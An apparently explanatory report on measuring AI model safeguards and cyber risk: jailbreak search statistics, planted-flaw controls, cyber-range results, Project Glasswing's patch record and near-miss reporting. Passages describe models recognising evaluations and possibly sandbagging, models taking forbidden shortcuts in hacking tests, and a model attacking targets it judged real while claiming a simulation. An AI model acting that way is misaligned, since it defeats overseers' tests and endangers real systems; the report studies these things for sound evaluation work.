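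Longer searches also give developers more time to notice an attacker. Suppose each hour of attempts carries a 20 per cent chance (an invented figure) that the developer closes the account. An attacker who needs ten minutes would finish 96 per cent of the time, but one who needs seven hours would finish only 21 per cent. An attacker who can easily open new accounts would be less affected.

Many attackers can search for a jailbreak at once. Suppose an ordinary attacker needs 700 hours on average, a hundred times as long as an expert, and 1,000 attackers start at the same time. If they search independently and at a constant rate, the first would succeed after 42 minutes on average. If that person publishes the jailbreak, everyone else can copy it in minutes. If a model takes experts many hours to jailbreak, that difficulty therefore protects it best when attackers don't share their methods,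 or when the developer blocks published jailbreaks quickly.

The institute also warns that its measure of biological jailbreaks doesn't assess whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could follow it. This is less of a concern for the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks, because some of them let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing attacks. The jailbreaks also didn't appear to lower the model's scores on public hacking tests.

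Attackers can also switch to an open-weight model. AISI found in July 2026 that recent open models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even a perfect safeguard on a closed model may therefore keep a given ability from attackers for only a few months.

### Attempts that end without success

Some teams run out of time before they find a jailbreak. Statisticians call such results censored, because the evaluator knows only that the search would have taken longer than the time available. Leaving out these results makes a model look easier to break than it is.

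In a hypothetical test, one team finds a universal jailbreak after 4 hours, a second finds one after 6, and a third stops at 10 hours without finding one. The average of the two successful times is 5 hours, but this ignores the team that had the most trouble. Counting the third team as succeeding at 10 hours raises the average to 6.7 hours, which is still too low.

If the chance of success in each hour is constant, the evaluator should divide all the hours spent by the number of successes:

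**Mean time to a jailbreak = total hours ÷ successes = (4 + 6 + 10) ÷ 2 = 10 hours**

Including the unfinished search doubles the estimate from 5 hours to 10. But two successes are very little data, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 hours to 83, so an evaluator couldn't tell whether this model was harder to break than one that took 20 hours.

The constant rate is an assumption. Testers may try their best ideas first, making success less likely over time, or they may learn how the safeguards work and speed up. The Kaplan–Meier method, common in medical research, doesn't require this assumption. After each success, it multiplies the share of searches still going by the share of active teams that didn't succeed. Here, two-thirds of searches would still be going after 4 hours and one-third after 6. The estimate stays at one-third until 10 hours, and the method can't be used to estimate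 the share after that.

Both calculations also assume that a team's reason for stopping was unrelated to its chance of success had it continued. A deadline set in advance meets this condition, but running out of ideas probably doesn't, because a team that had run out would have been less likely than other teams to succeed in the next hour. Reviewers should record why each search ended as well as when.

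In a recent test of hacking ability, GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated company network in 11 of 12 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the other run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting the stopped run as a failure would unfairly lower the model's success rate. But dropping it can make the model look slightly too fast, because longer runs are more likely to be interrupted by a fault. The fairest treatment is to keep the hours before the fault and mark the run as unfinished.

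Time limits affect tests of ability in the same way. GPT-6 Astra's median time on that network was 42.6 hours. If the testers had stopped every run after a day, they would have recorded more than half of the successful runs as failures.

### The rule of three

When no attempt succeeds, the evaluator can't calculate an average time but can still put an upper limit on the success rate. After n independent failed attempts, the true rate is probably no higher than 3 ÷ n. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

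The rule estimates the highest success rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3 ÷ n, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher. If all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set, fail, the exact limit is 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174. The true rate could be close to that limit or zero.

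The rule also applies to hours of searching. The public bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,000 hours. If participants find jailbreaks at a constant rate, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 per 1,000 hours, so the average search would take at least 330 hours. This figure applies to people with similar skills and access. Government experts who can see inside the filters might need far less time.

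### How much a clean result should change an official's mind

An upper limit doesn't tell an official how far to change an opinion. Kaur calculates this with a likelihood ratio, which compares the chance of a clean result from an unsafe model with the chance from an acceptable one. In the main calculations, the acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as the unsafe model, because safety reports often claim improvements of about that size:

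**Likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − unsafe rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]^n**

Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time and an acceptable model does so 0.5 per cent of the time. The chance of 520 harmless answers in a row is then 0.54 per cent for the unsafe model and 7.4 per cent for the acceptable one. The ratio of these chances is 0.073, so an official who began at even odds and saw such a run should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at 6.8 per cent.

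If the rates are instead 1 in 10,000 for the unsafe model and 1 in 20,000 for the acceptable one, the unsafe model would produce a clean result 94.9 per cent of the time and the acceptable one 97.4 per cent. A clean result would then lower the official's estimate that the model is unsafe only from 50 per cent to 49.3.

Kaur reports the strength of evidence in bits, where each bit halves or doubles the odds. The figures for four possible rates are:

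| Unsafe model's harm rate | Chance of 520 clean answers anyway | Evidence from a clean result | Clean prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 3.8 bits | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.38 bits | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.04 bits | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.004 bits | 299,572 |

A test set of ordinary size can provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Rare failures still matter for a popular model. If people sent it a million dangerous requests, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 100 harmful answers.

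The number of bits depends on which two rates are compared. If the acceptable model never gave a harmful answer, 520 prompts with no harmful answers would provide 7.5 bits of evidence against a rate of 1 per cent, about twice the earlier figure. A report that gives the bits without both rates is hard to interpret.

The number of prompts should also depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an official thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially considers the model as likely to be unsafe as safe. Kaur calculates that the official needs 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1 per cent, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical maximum and concludes that officials need other kinds of evidence for rarer harms. Automated testers can send far more prompts, but the extra ones help only if they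 differ enough to count as separate attempts.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can outweigh a single failure. With 520 prompts, this is true if an unsafe model's failure rate is above 0.13 per cent. But above 0.27 per cent, a single failure is also evidence that the model is acceptable, because an unsafe model would be expected to fail more often. At a rate of 1 per cent, for example, it would fail about five times in 520 prompts. So the rate must be between 0.13 and 0.27 per cent for a clean result to outweigh a failure that counts against the model. And if the question is whether the model can produce a particular harmful output at all, one reproducible failure is enough to show that it can.

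### Positive controls and planted flaws

So far, the calculations have covered fixed lists of prompts. Expert red teams work differently, changing their approach in response to each answer. Kaur extends the method to them by asking how often the team would succeed against an unsafe model and how often against a safe one. The gap between those rates determines how much a failure to find anything is worth. Kaur's illustrative rates give:

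| Success against an unsafe model | Success against a safe model | A clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 |

All three teams succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models. But if a team succeeds equally often against safe models, perhaps because it counts trivial rule-breaking as a success, its results provide no evidence about whether a model is safe.

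Reviewers can measure the first rate with a positive control, which is a case where they already know the right answer. For example, a laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests a sample known to contain the virus, to check that the test detects it. AI reviewers can give the red team a model with a known dangerous ability, or they can plant a flaw by deliberately weakening a safeguard and see whether the team notices.

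Suppose the developer prepares ten copies of a model with planted flaws and ten without, and doesn't tell the team which is which. In this invented example, the team reports a serious flaw in eight of the flawed copies and one of the others. If it then finds nothing in the real model, an official who initially put the chance of a serious flaw at 50 per cent should lower it to 18 per cent. If the team had caught only three of the ten planted flaws, the official should lower it only to 44 per cent.

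Ten copies give only a rough estimate, since eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 44 to 97 per cent. The planted flaws also have to resemble real ones. Engineers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and testers may find those more easily than unexpected ones. Kaur says laboratories often build suitable control models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether a clean result means that the model is safe or that the test is weak.

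Red teams' success rate against safe models is harder to measure, because nobody can be certain that a model is safe. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible rate, which gives a cautious figure for the value of a clean result.

### When attempts are not independent

The rule of three and Kaur's ratios treat each attempt as independent, like a coin toss. Test prompts are rarely independent, because their writers often produce many versions of the same idea. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated prompts.

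A standard correction from survey research divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is how closely results within a group agree. With groups of ten and a modest ρ of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a limit of 1.1 per cent instead of 0.57. With groups of 25, they are equivalent to about 153, and the limit rises to 2 per cent. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model for published limits.

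The correction can be much larger for expert red teams. Under Kaur's definition, an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. Another trial would need a fresh start with a different person or a new random seed.

This weakens the evidence from the private tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which four teams found no jailbreak that met the criteria. If each team counts as one independent trial, their results are compatible with a 53 per cent chance that the next such team would find one. Treating thousands of their messages as separate trials would wrongly give a far lower figure.

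A limit also applies only to the kind of prompt the testers used. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. Prompts within the test sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. But most of those questions came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. Attackers also keep looking for a prompt that works rather than choosing prompts at random, so a model that refuses all 520 test prompts could still have a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard.

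Kaur also acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions because developers publish few real ones. The results for rare harms would change if adaptive testers could find such harms with far fewer attempts than independent trials require. Kaur thinks the most important open question for the method is whether they can. The formulas are most useful before a test begins, when reviewers can still decide to run more trials or add a positive control.

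### Models that recognise a test

A positive control can mislead if the real model behaves differently under test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised an evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but one that did change could refuse requests more carefully during a review than afterwards, or hide an ability that reviewers were trying to measure.

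In its 2025 report, the AI Security Institute said that models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to, but that it hadn't caught any doing so unprompted. It may have missed some cases, because its detection methods became less accurate when it tried them on a larger model with a more complicated task.

Suppose a red team normally succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. A clean result then divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. If unsafe models detect the test and hide the problem 30 per cent of the time, the team's success rate against them falls to 63 per cent, and a clean result divides the odds by only 2.4. Repeating the test may not help, because a model that detects it once will probably detect it again.

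Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed test environment. Despite AISI's first attempts to hide the details, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and pieced together some of the institute's research history.

Cheating can also make models look more capable than they are. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which models had to break into simulated systems to find hidden strings of text. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried shortcuts or forbidden actions. If testers count successes achieved this way as normal, the score will overstate how well a model can do the intended task. Reviewers need to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones, since finding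 an unexpected shortcut may itself be a dangerous skill.

Testers' choices can hide a model's abilities even when the model isn't deceiving anyone. When the AI Security Institute improved the tools and instructions it gave to one leading model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A clean result from a poorly equipped model may therefore reflect the equipment more than a lack of ability.

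### When every model passes

Tests of hacking ability become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated when the best models pass it nearly every time, so evaluators can no longer use it to tell which model is more capable or how much a new one has advanced.

Models have quickly saturated the cyber ranges of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also reported that a newer version soon finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a range that had defeated every earlier model.

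The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, says the network had stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The institute's chief executive said he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", as quoted in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

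GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the range wasn't easy for every recent model, but the success rates are too uncertain to show whether the two Astra models differ. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, and 11 out of 11 with one as low as 76. GPT-6.2 Astra was still faster and cheaper, with a median run of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

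Perfect scores on Zero Energy show how much harm could follow if the models' cyber safeguards failed, so the time to a universal jailbreak is more important for these models than it was for weaker ones. The scores don't show that a member of the public could use the models to break into a real company. The testers had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

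Reviewers can keep a test useful for longer by including tasks of very different difficulty, as the security company Irregular does with real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its easy challenges rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and on its hard ones from 17 to 39 per cent. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so the test can still measure improvement. But reviewers also need a positive control to interpret those zeros. Unless someone has shown that an Elite challenge can be solved, they can't tell whether the models lacked the skill or the target had no flaw within reach.

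## Measuring the head start given to defenders

A model that can break into a test network can also help the owner of a real one find its weak points. Giving defenders early access to such a model involves more steps that an evaluator can date and count than any other way a review might reduce harm. Defenders find a flaw, confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainer. The maintainer writes a patch, and users install it. If all this happens before the developer releases the model, attackers who use the model to look for that flaw will find it already patched.

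### From a flaw to a protected machine

| Step | Measure |
|---|---|
| Find | Distinct candidate flaws, with the money and computing time spent |
| Confirm | Share of checked candidates that an outside expert can reproduce |
| Report | Days from confirmation to report |
| Patch | Median days from report to patch |
| Install | Share of affected machines running the patched version |
| Release | Share of machines protected on the day attackers get a comparable model |

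The last measure matters most, and the others help explain it. The median patch time has to include flaws that are still unpatched. Leaving them out makes repairs look faster than they are, just as leaving out unfinished searches makes a model look easier to jailbreak.

A patch protects users only after they install it. Phones and browsers often update themselves within days, but a hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve the patch and then schedule downtime to install it. Many flaws are in shared code that other companies build into their own products, so each of those companies has to issue an update before its customers can install anything. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw is, which can leave users who are slow to install it in more danger than before.

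### Project Glasswing's record

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software and had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers, often volunteers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can measure only this open-source work. The public record doesn't include flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

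On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Open-source findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not counted |

The outside firms had reviewed 1,862 of the reported findings. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers asked for unchecked reports. It warns that these 3,225 may include false positives.

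Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, is harshly critical of Glasswing's record. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 of the ledger's 7,349 entries as marked fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sent another 4,866 to maintainers and had not yet reported 193.

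The success rate depends heavily on which counts an evaluator compares. The 217 fixes are 0.6 per cent of all candidates, most of which nobody has checked yet, and 4 per cent of the findings that the ledger lists as reported or fixed. The dashboard's 629 patches are 12 per cent of its reported findings.

Anthropic's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen notes that only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar gap, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Over the next two months, the ledger's total rose by 15 and the dashboard's by 208. VulnCheck's complaint that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes is therefore accurate for the ledger, but the number of flaws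 repaired in that period was probably much higher.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings. VulnCheck also seems to have misread the 1,654 entries marked as duplicates, taking them as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. Flaws that outsiders already knew about can instead appear among the 419 withdrawn entries. Garrity has better evidence of the drawbacks of waiting, which is that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

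The criticism is stronger on the burden for maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that the project has published, its maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, so other projects probably get a higher share of real flaws. But severity ratings are a more general problem. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent of the same findings that way. Maintainers can't use the ratings to decide what to fix first if nine in ten findings are rated high or critical.

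Anthropic's explanation is that human review is "the rate limiting step" and that patches take a long time to create. In May, it also reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and project partner, had over five times as many patches as usual. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 large organisations recorded 142 per cent more high and critical flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the models, so some of that rise may be due to spending rather than a better model.

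The dashboard also gives a rough lower limit on the median repair time for open-source flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a copy of the dashboard's text on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists. Even if all 629 patches known by November were for those flaws, maintainers had patched only 39 per cent of them at least 164 days after they were reported. The median repair time was therefore more than five months, unless Anthropic later removed over a fifth of the flaws as duplicates or mistakes.

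Cornelißen's smaller scanning project has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, whose maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. Its staff check and prove every finding before reporting it. Anthropic has sent a similar number of reports per project (7.5, compared with 8), so that number doesn't explain the difference in repair rates. Careful checking may explain part of it, but many of Anthropic's reports were only weeks old in November, so maintainers may not have had time to fix those flaws.

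### The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury until 2 July 2026 to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. Under the text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse coordinates searches for flaws so that participants don't interfere with each other, confirms the flaws, and sets priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. It is therefore well placed to record the date of each step from discovery to distribution. The order doesn't require it to publish those dates or to check whether users install the patches.

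Anthropic's ledger shows how the clearinghouse could publish a record without helping attackers. For each unrevealed flaw, the ledger lists a hash, a short code computed from the full description. It is impractical to work back from the hash to the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't rewritten the finding since it published the hash.

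The hashes are weaker evidence of when Anthropic found each flaw, because the dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day an entry first appeared in the ledger. Anthropic also updates the ledger in large batches. A clearinghouse that published each hash on the day it confirmed a flaw would give evaluators a reliable starting date.

### How often attackers exploit flaws

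Fixing a flaw prevents harm only if someone would have exploited it. The main public catalogue of software flaws had 93,450 new entries for 2026 by 9 November, according to VulnCheck. An evaluator needs to know both the total and the share that attackers exploit, because if the total rises and the share stays the same, attackers exploit more flaws.

VulnCheck traced 442 of those entries to Anthropic and knows of attackers exploiting only two of them, or 0.45 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.6 per cent. Exploitation could be rare because the flaws are of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck concludes, or because patches reached users in time. The low rate therefore can't show whether the head start was unnecessary or worked.

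An evaluator needs the exploitation rate for flaws that are still unpatched when attackers get a comparable model. That rate could be much higher than 0.45 per cent.

### An invented case with 200 flaws

Trusted partners find 200 flaws on the day they receive a model, and the developer releases it 30 days later. The median time to a patch is 60 days. If maintainers patch flaws at a constant rate, the share patched by release is:

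**Share patched = 1 − 0.5^(days of early access ÷ median patch time) = 1 − 0.5^(30 ÷ 60) = 29.3%**

About 59 of the 200 flaws have a patch when the model comes out. Assume that attackers exploit 1.4 per cent of unpatched flaws, which is near the top of the plausible range for those Anthropic found. Without early access, they would then have exploited 2.8 of the 200. Patching 59 of them avoids 0.8 exploited flaws and leaves 2.0. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

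| Change to the case | Flaws closed at release | Exploited flaws avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 0.8 |
| Attackers exploit 5% of flaws | 59 | 2.9 |
| Median patch time is 164 days | 24 | 0.3 |
| Maintainers patch 20 severe flaws first | 68 | 1.7 |
| The 20 severe flaws take longest to patch | 56 | 0.6 |
| Users take a median of 30 days to install patches | 17 | 0.2 |

In the two rows about severe flaws, attackers exploit 10 per cent of the 20 severe flaws and 0.44 per cent of the rest, which keeps the average at 1.4 per cent. If maintainers patch the severe flaws in a median of 15 days, they patch 15 of them before release. If the severe flaws are the hardest to repair and take a median of 120 days, they patch only three. The total number of patches differs by only a fifth, but early access prevents the exploitation of three times as many flaws when maintainers patch the severe ones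 faster. An evaluator should therefore report patch times separately for each severity level, using the maintainers' ratings where they exist.

Of the factors in the table, slow installation reduces the benefit of early access the most. Maintainers still issue 59 patches, but the average machine has only 17 of them installed when the model is released. The 0.2 in that row assumes that attackers strike as soon as the model comes out. If they spread their attacks evenly over the days when machines are exposed, early access would avoid about 0.6 exploited flaws, because it also brings forward installations that happen after release.

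Disclosure deadlines can also change these results. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw's details, with a possible 14-day extension, VulnCheck reported in June. From January 2027 it plans to allow 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If the median time to patch were 60 days, 71 per cent of flaws would still be unpatched after 30 days and 35 per cent after 90. The shorter deadline will help users only if it makes maintainers patch much faster.

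All these estimates assume that every flaw was found sooner because of early access. If older models would have found half of the 200 just as soon, each result in the last column would halve. Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more that it produced fewer false alarms and judged severity better. An evaluator can measure how much the new model adds by giving the previous best model the same code and budget, then counting how many of the new model's flaws it misses.

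### When the head start ends

Thirty days may be the wrong length for the window, because defenders keep their head start only until attackers get a comparable ability. Good safeguards can extend the head start beyond the model's release, while a rival model with weak safeguards can end it sooner. An open-weight model of equal ability ends it permanently, since attackers can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies.

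One estimate of the time available to defenders comes from Epoch AI, which combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into a single score and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Models following that trend would reach the same score around November 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of July 2026 to May 2027 (three to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already about three months ahead of the trend. The tests mostly measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, so the estimate is less informative about how long defenders lead in finding flaws.

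The gap between closed and open-weight models measures the head start more directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at one simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

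Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The results appear in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for developing attacks from 41 known browser flaws | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
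| Flaws taken to the most serious level of attack | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average steps completed on a 32-step simulated network | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't block any of the work.

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts, although the averages suggest that defenders still had a comfortable lead. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The head start may therefore end much sooner for small, weakly defended networks, which the testers thought Kimi K3 could attack on its own, than for harder targets. Reviewers should estimate a separate end date for each kind of target.

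Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of the gap. Moonshot announced it in October and said it had reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 is only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which Glasswing's partners had received in April.

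Those partners therefore had about seven months before anyone could download a model of similar ability, compared with 30 days in the invented case. With seven months of early access, maintainers in that case would patch 182 of the 200 flaws if the median time to patch were 60 days, or 118 if it were 164 days. In reality, open-source maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported, partly because many of the reports came late in the period.

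Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had progressed so far that the dispute about restricting access no longer mattered. Kimi K3's results in July suggest that this was premature. By November the claim was much closer to the truth for models at the level of Mythos 5, but stronger closed models had appeared by then, beginning a new head start for defenders.

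### Defenders outside the trusted group

A serious objection to early access is that the delay also keeps useful tools from defenders who aren't trusted partners. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only to approved customers. It completed 95.0 per cent of a set of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5 per cent for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concedes that its public safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and argues for giving approved defenders everywhere access before attackers use such abilities at scale. OpenAI has a commercial interest in wide access, but a hospital that can't get the specialised model still loses help with its defence.

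How much the hospital loses from a delay depends on which tools attackers already have. An immediate public release would give the model to the hospital and its attackers on the same day. A 30-day delay postpones access for both, so the hospital is no worse off against attackers who need this particular model. But it loses 30 days of better defence against attackers who already have another tool that works. The objection to delay therefore becomes stronger as open-weight models catch up.

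Supporters of early access can also reply that most small organisations don't look for flaws in the software they run. They depend on patches from large suppliers, many of which are likely to be trusted partners. More people searching for flaws would not necessarily lead to more repairs, because maintainers already have thousands of reports waiting. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* regard fixing flaws as the bottleneck. And if Epoch AI is right that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in developing attacks, being without it hinders outside defenders, who can search for flaws with older models, less than it hinders attackers.

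This reply is convincing for widely used products but weak for software that only one organisation runs. A local utility may have a control system that a contractor wrote years ago, and no supplier will be searching it for flaws. Access for vetted defenders, a middle course between a small group and a public release, would help. The order already asks CISA to help small operators get covered models where appropriate, and in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme to offer three levels of access. Reviewers can check whether such schemes reach the organisations that need them by recording how many small operators apply, how long approval takes and how many flaws those operators then repair.

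## Reporting and scoring near misses

Patch dates and installation rates show how well defenders have prepared, but not how close anyone came to serious damage. Near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but caused none or far less than they could have, provide some evidence of that. They are much more common than disasters, so an evaluator may learn something from them within a year or two.

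Suppose, with invented figures, that every major attack begins with the same kind of dangerous event, and that 1 in 100 of these events becomes a major attack. With 20 such events a year, there would be 0.2 major attacks a year. If review halved the events and the 1 in 100 rate held, attacks would halve too. An evaluator counting attacks would need 90 years to detect the change, by the earlier formula, while one counting dangerous events would need about 11 months. But if review prevented only events that were never going to get worse, the count of events would halve and the risk of a major attack would not change.

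### Deciding what counts

The broad definition is too loose for counting, because almost any blocked request could have led to harm with enough bad luck. A usable rule needs three conditions. First, something went wrong in the real world, outside the limits the developer or tester intended. Second, that event could realistically have led to a type of serious harm that the evaluator named in advance, such as several hospitals closing for a week. Third, that harm did not follow, or was much smaller than it could have been.

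| Case | Near miss? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers get past a safeguard in a sealed test | No | This is a finding, and nobody outside was in danger |
| A filter blocks a criminal's first request | No | The safeguard did its ordinary job |
| A criminal gets a working attack from a model, and the target's staff stop it | Yes | Only the last defence held |
| A filter is off for a month, with no known misuse | Yes | The danger lasted for a period, so the record needs start and end dates |
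| A model attacks a real company that it takes for part of an exercise | Yes | The company was in danger whatever the model believed |
| A model attacks a simulated company that it takes for real | No | This is a finding about the model's behaviour |
| An intruder takes a few hundred records and could have taken millions | Yes | The record should give the actual and the possible harm separately |

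The cases about belief matter because models often reason that a target is simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators who excused attacks because of such reasoning would discard some of the most informative cases.

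Existing databases classify events differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a public monitor that separates AI incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. A near miss can fall into either category. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated OECD entry, labels the event an incident on the grounds that the malfunction directly caused unauthorised access, even if that access could have led to much worse harm.

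### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

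The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme in 1975 to collect such warnings, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

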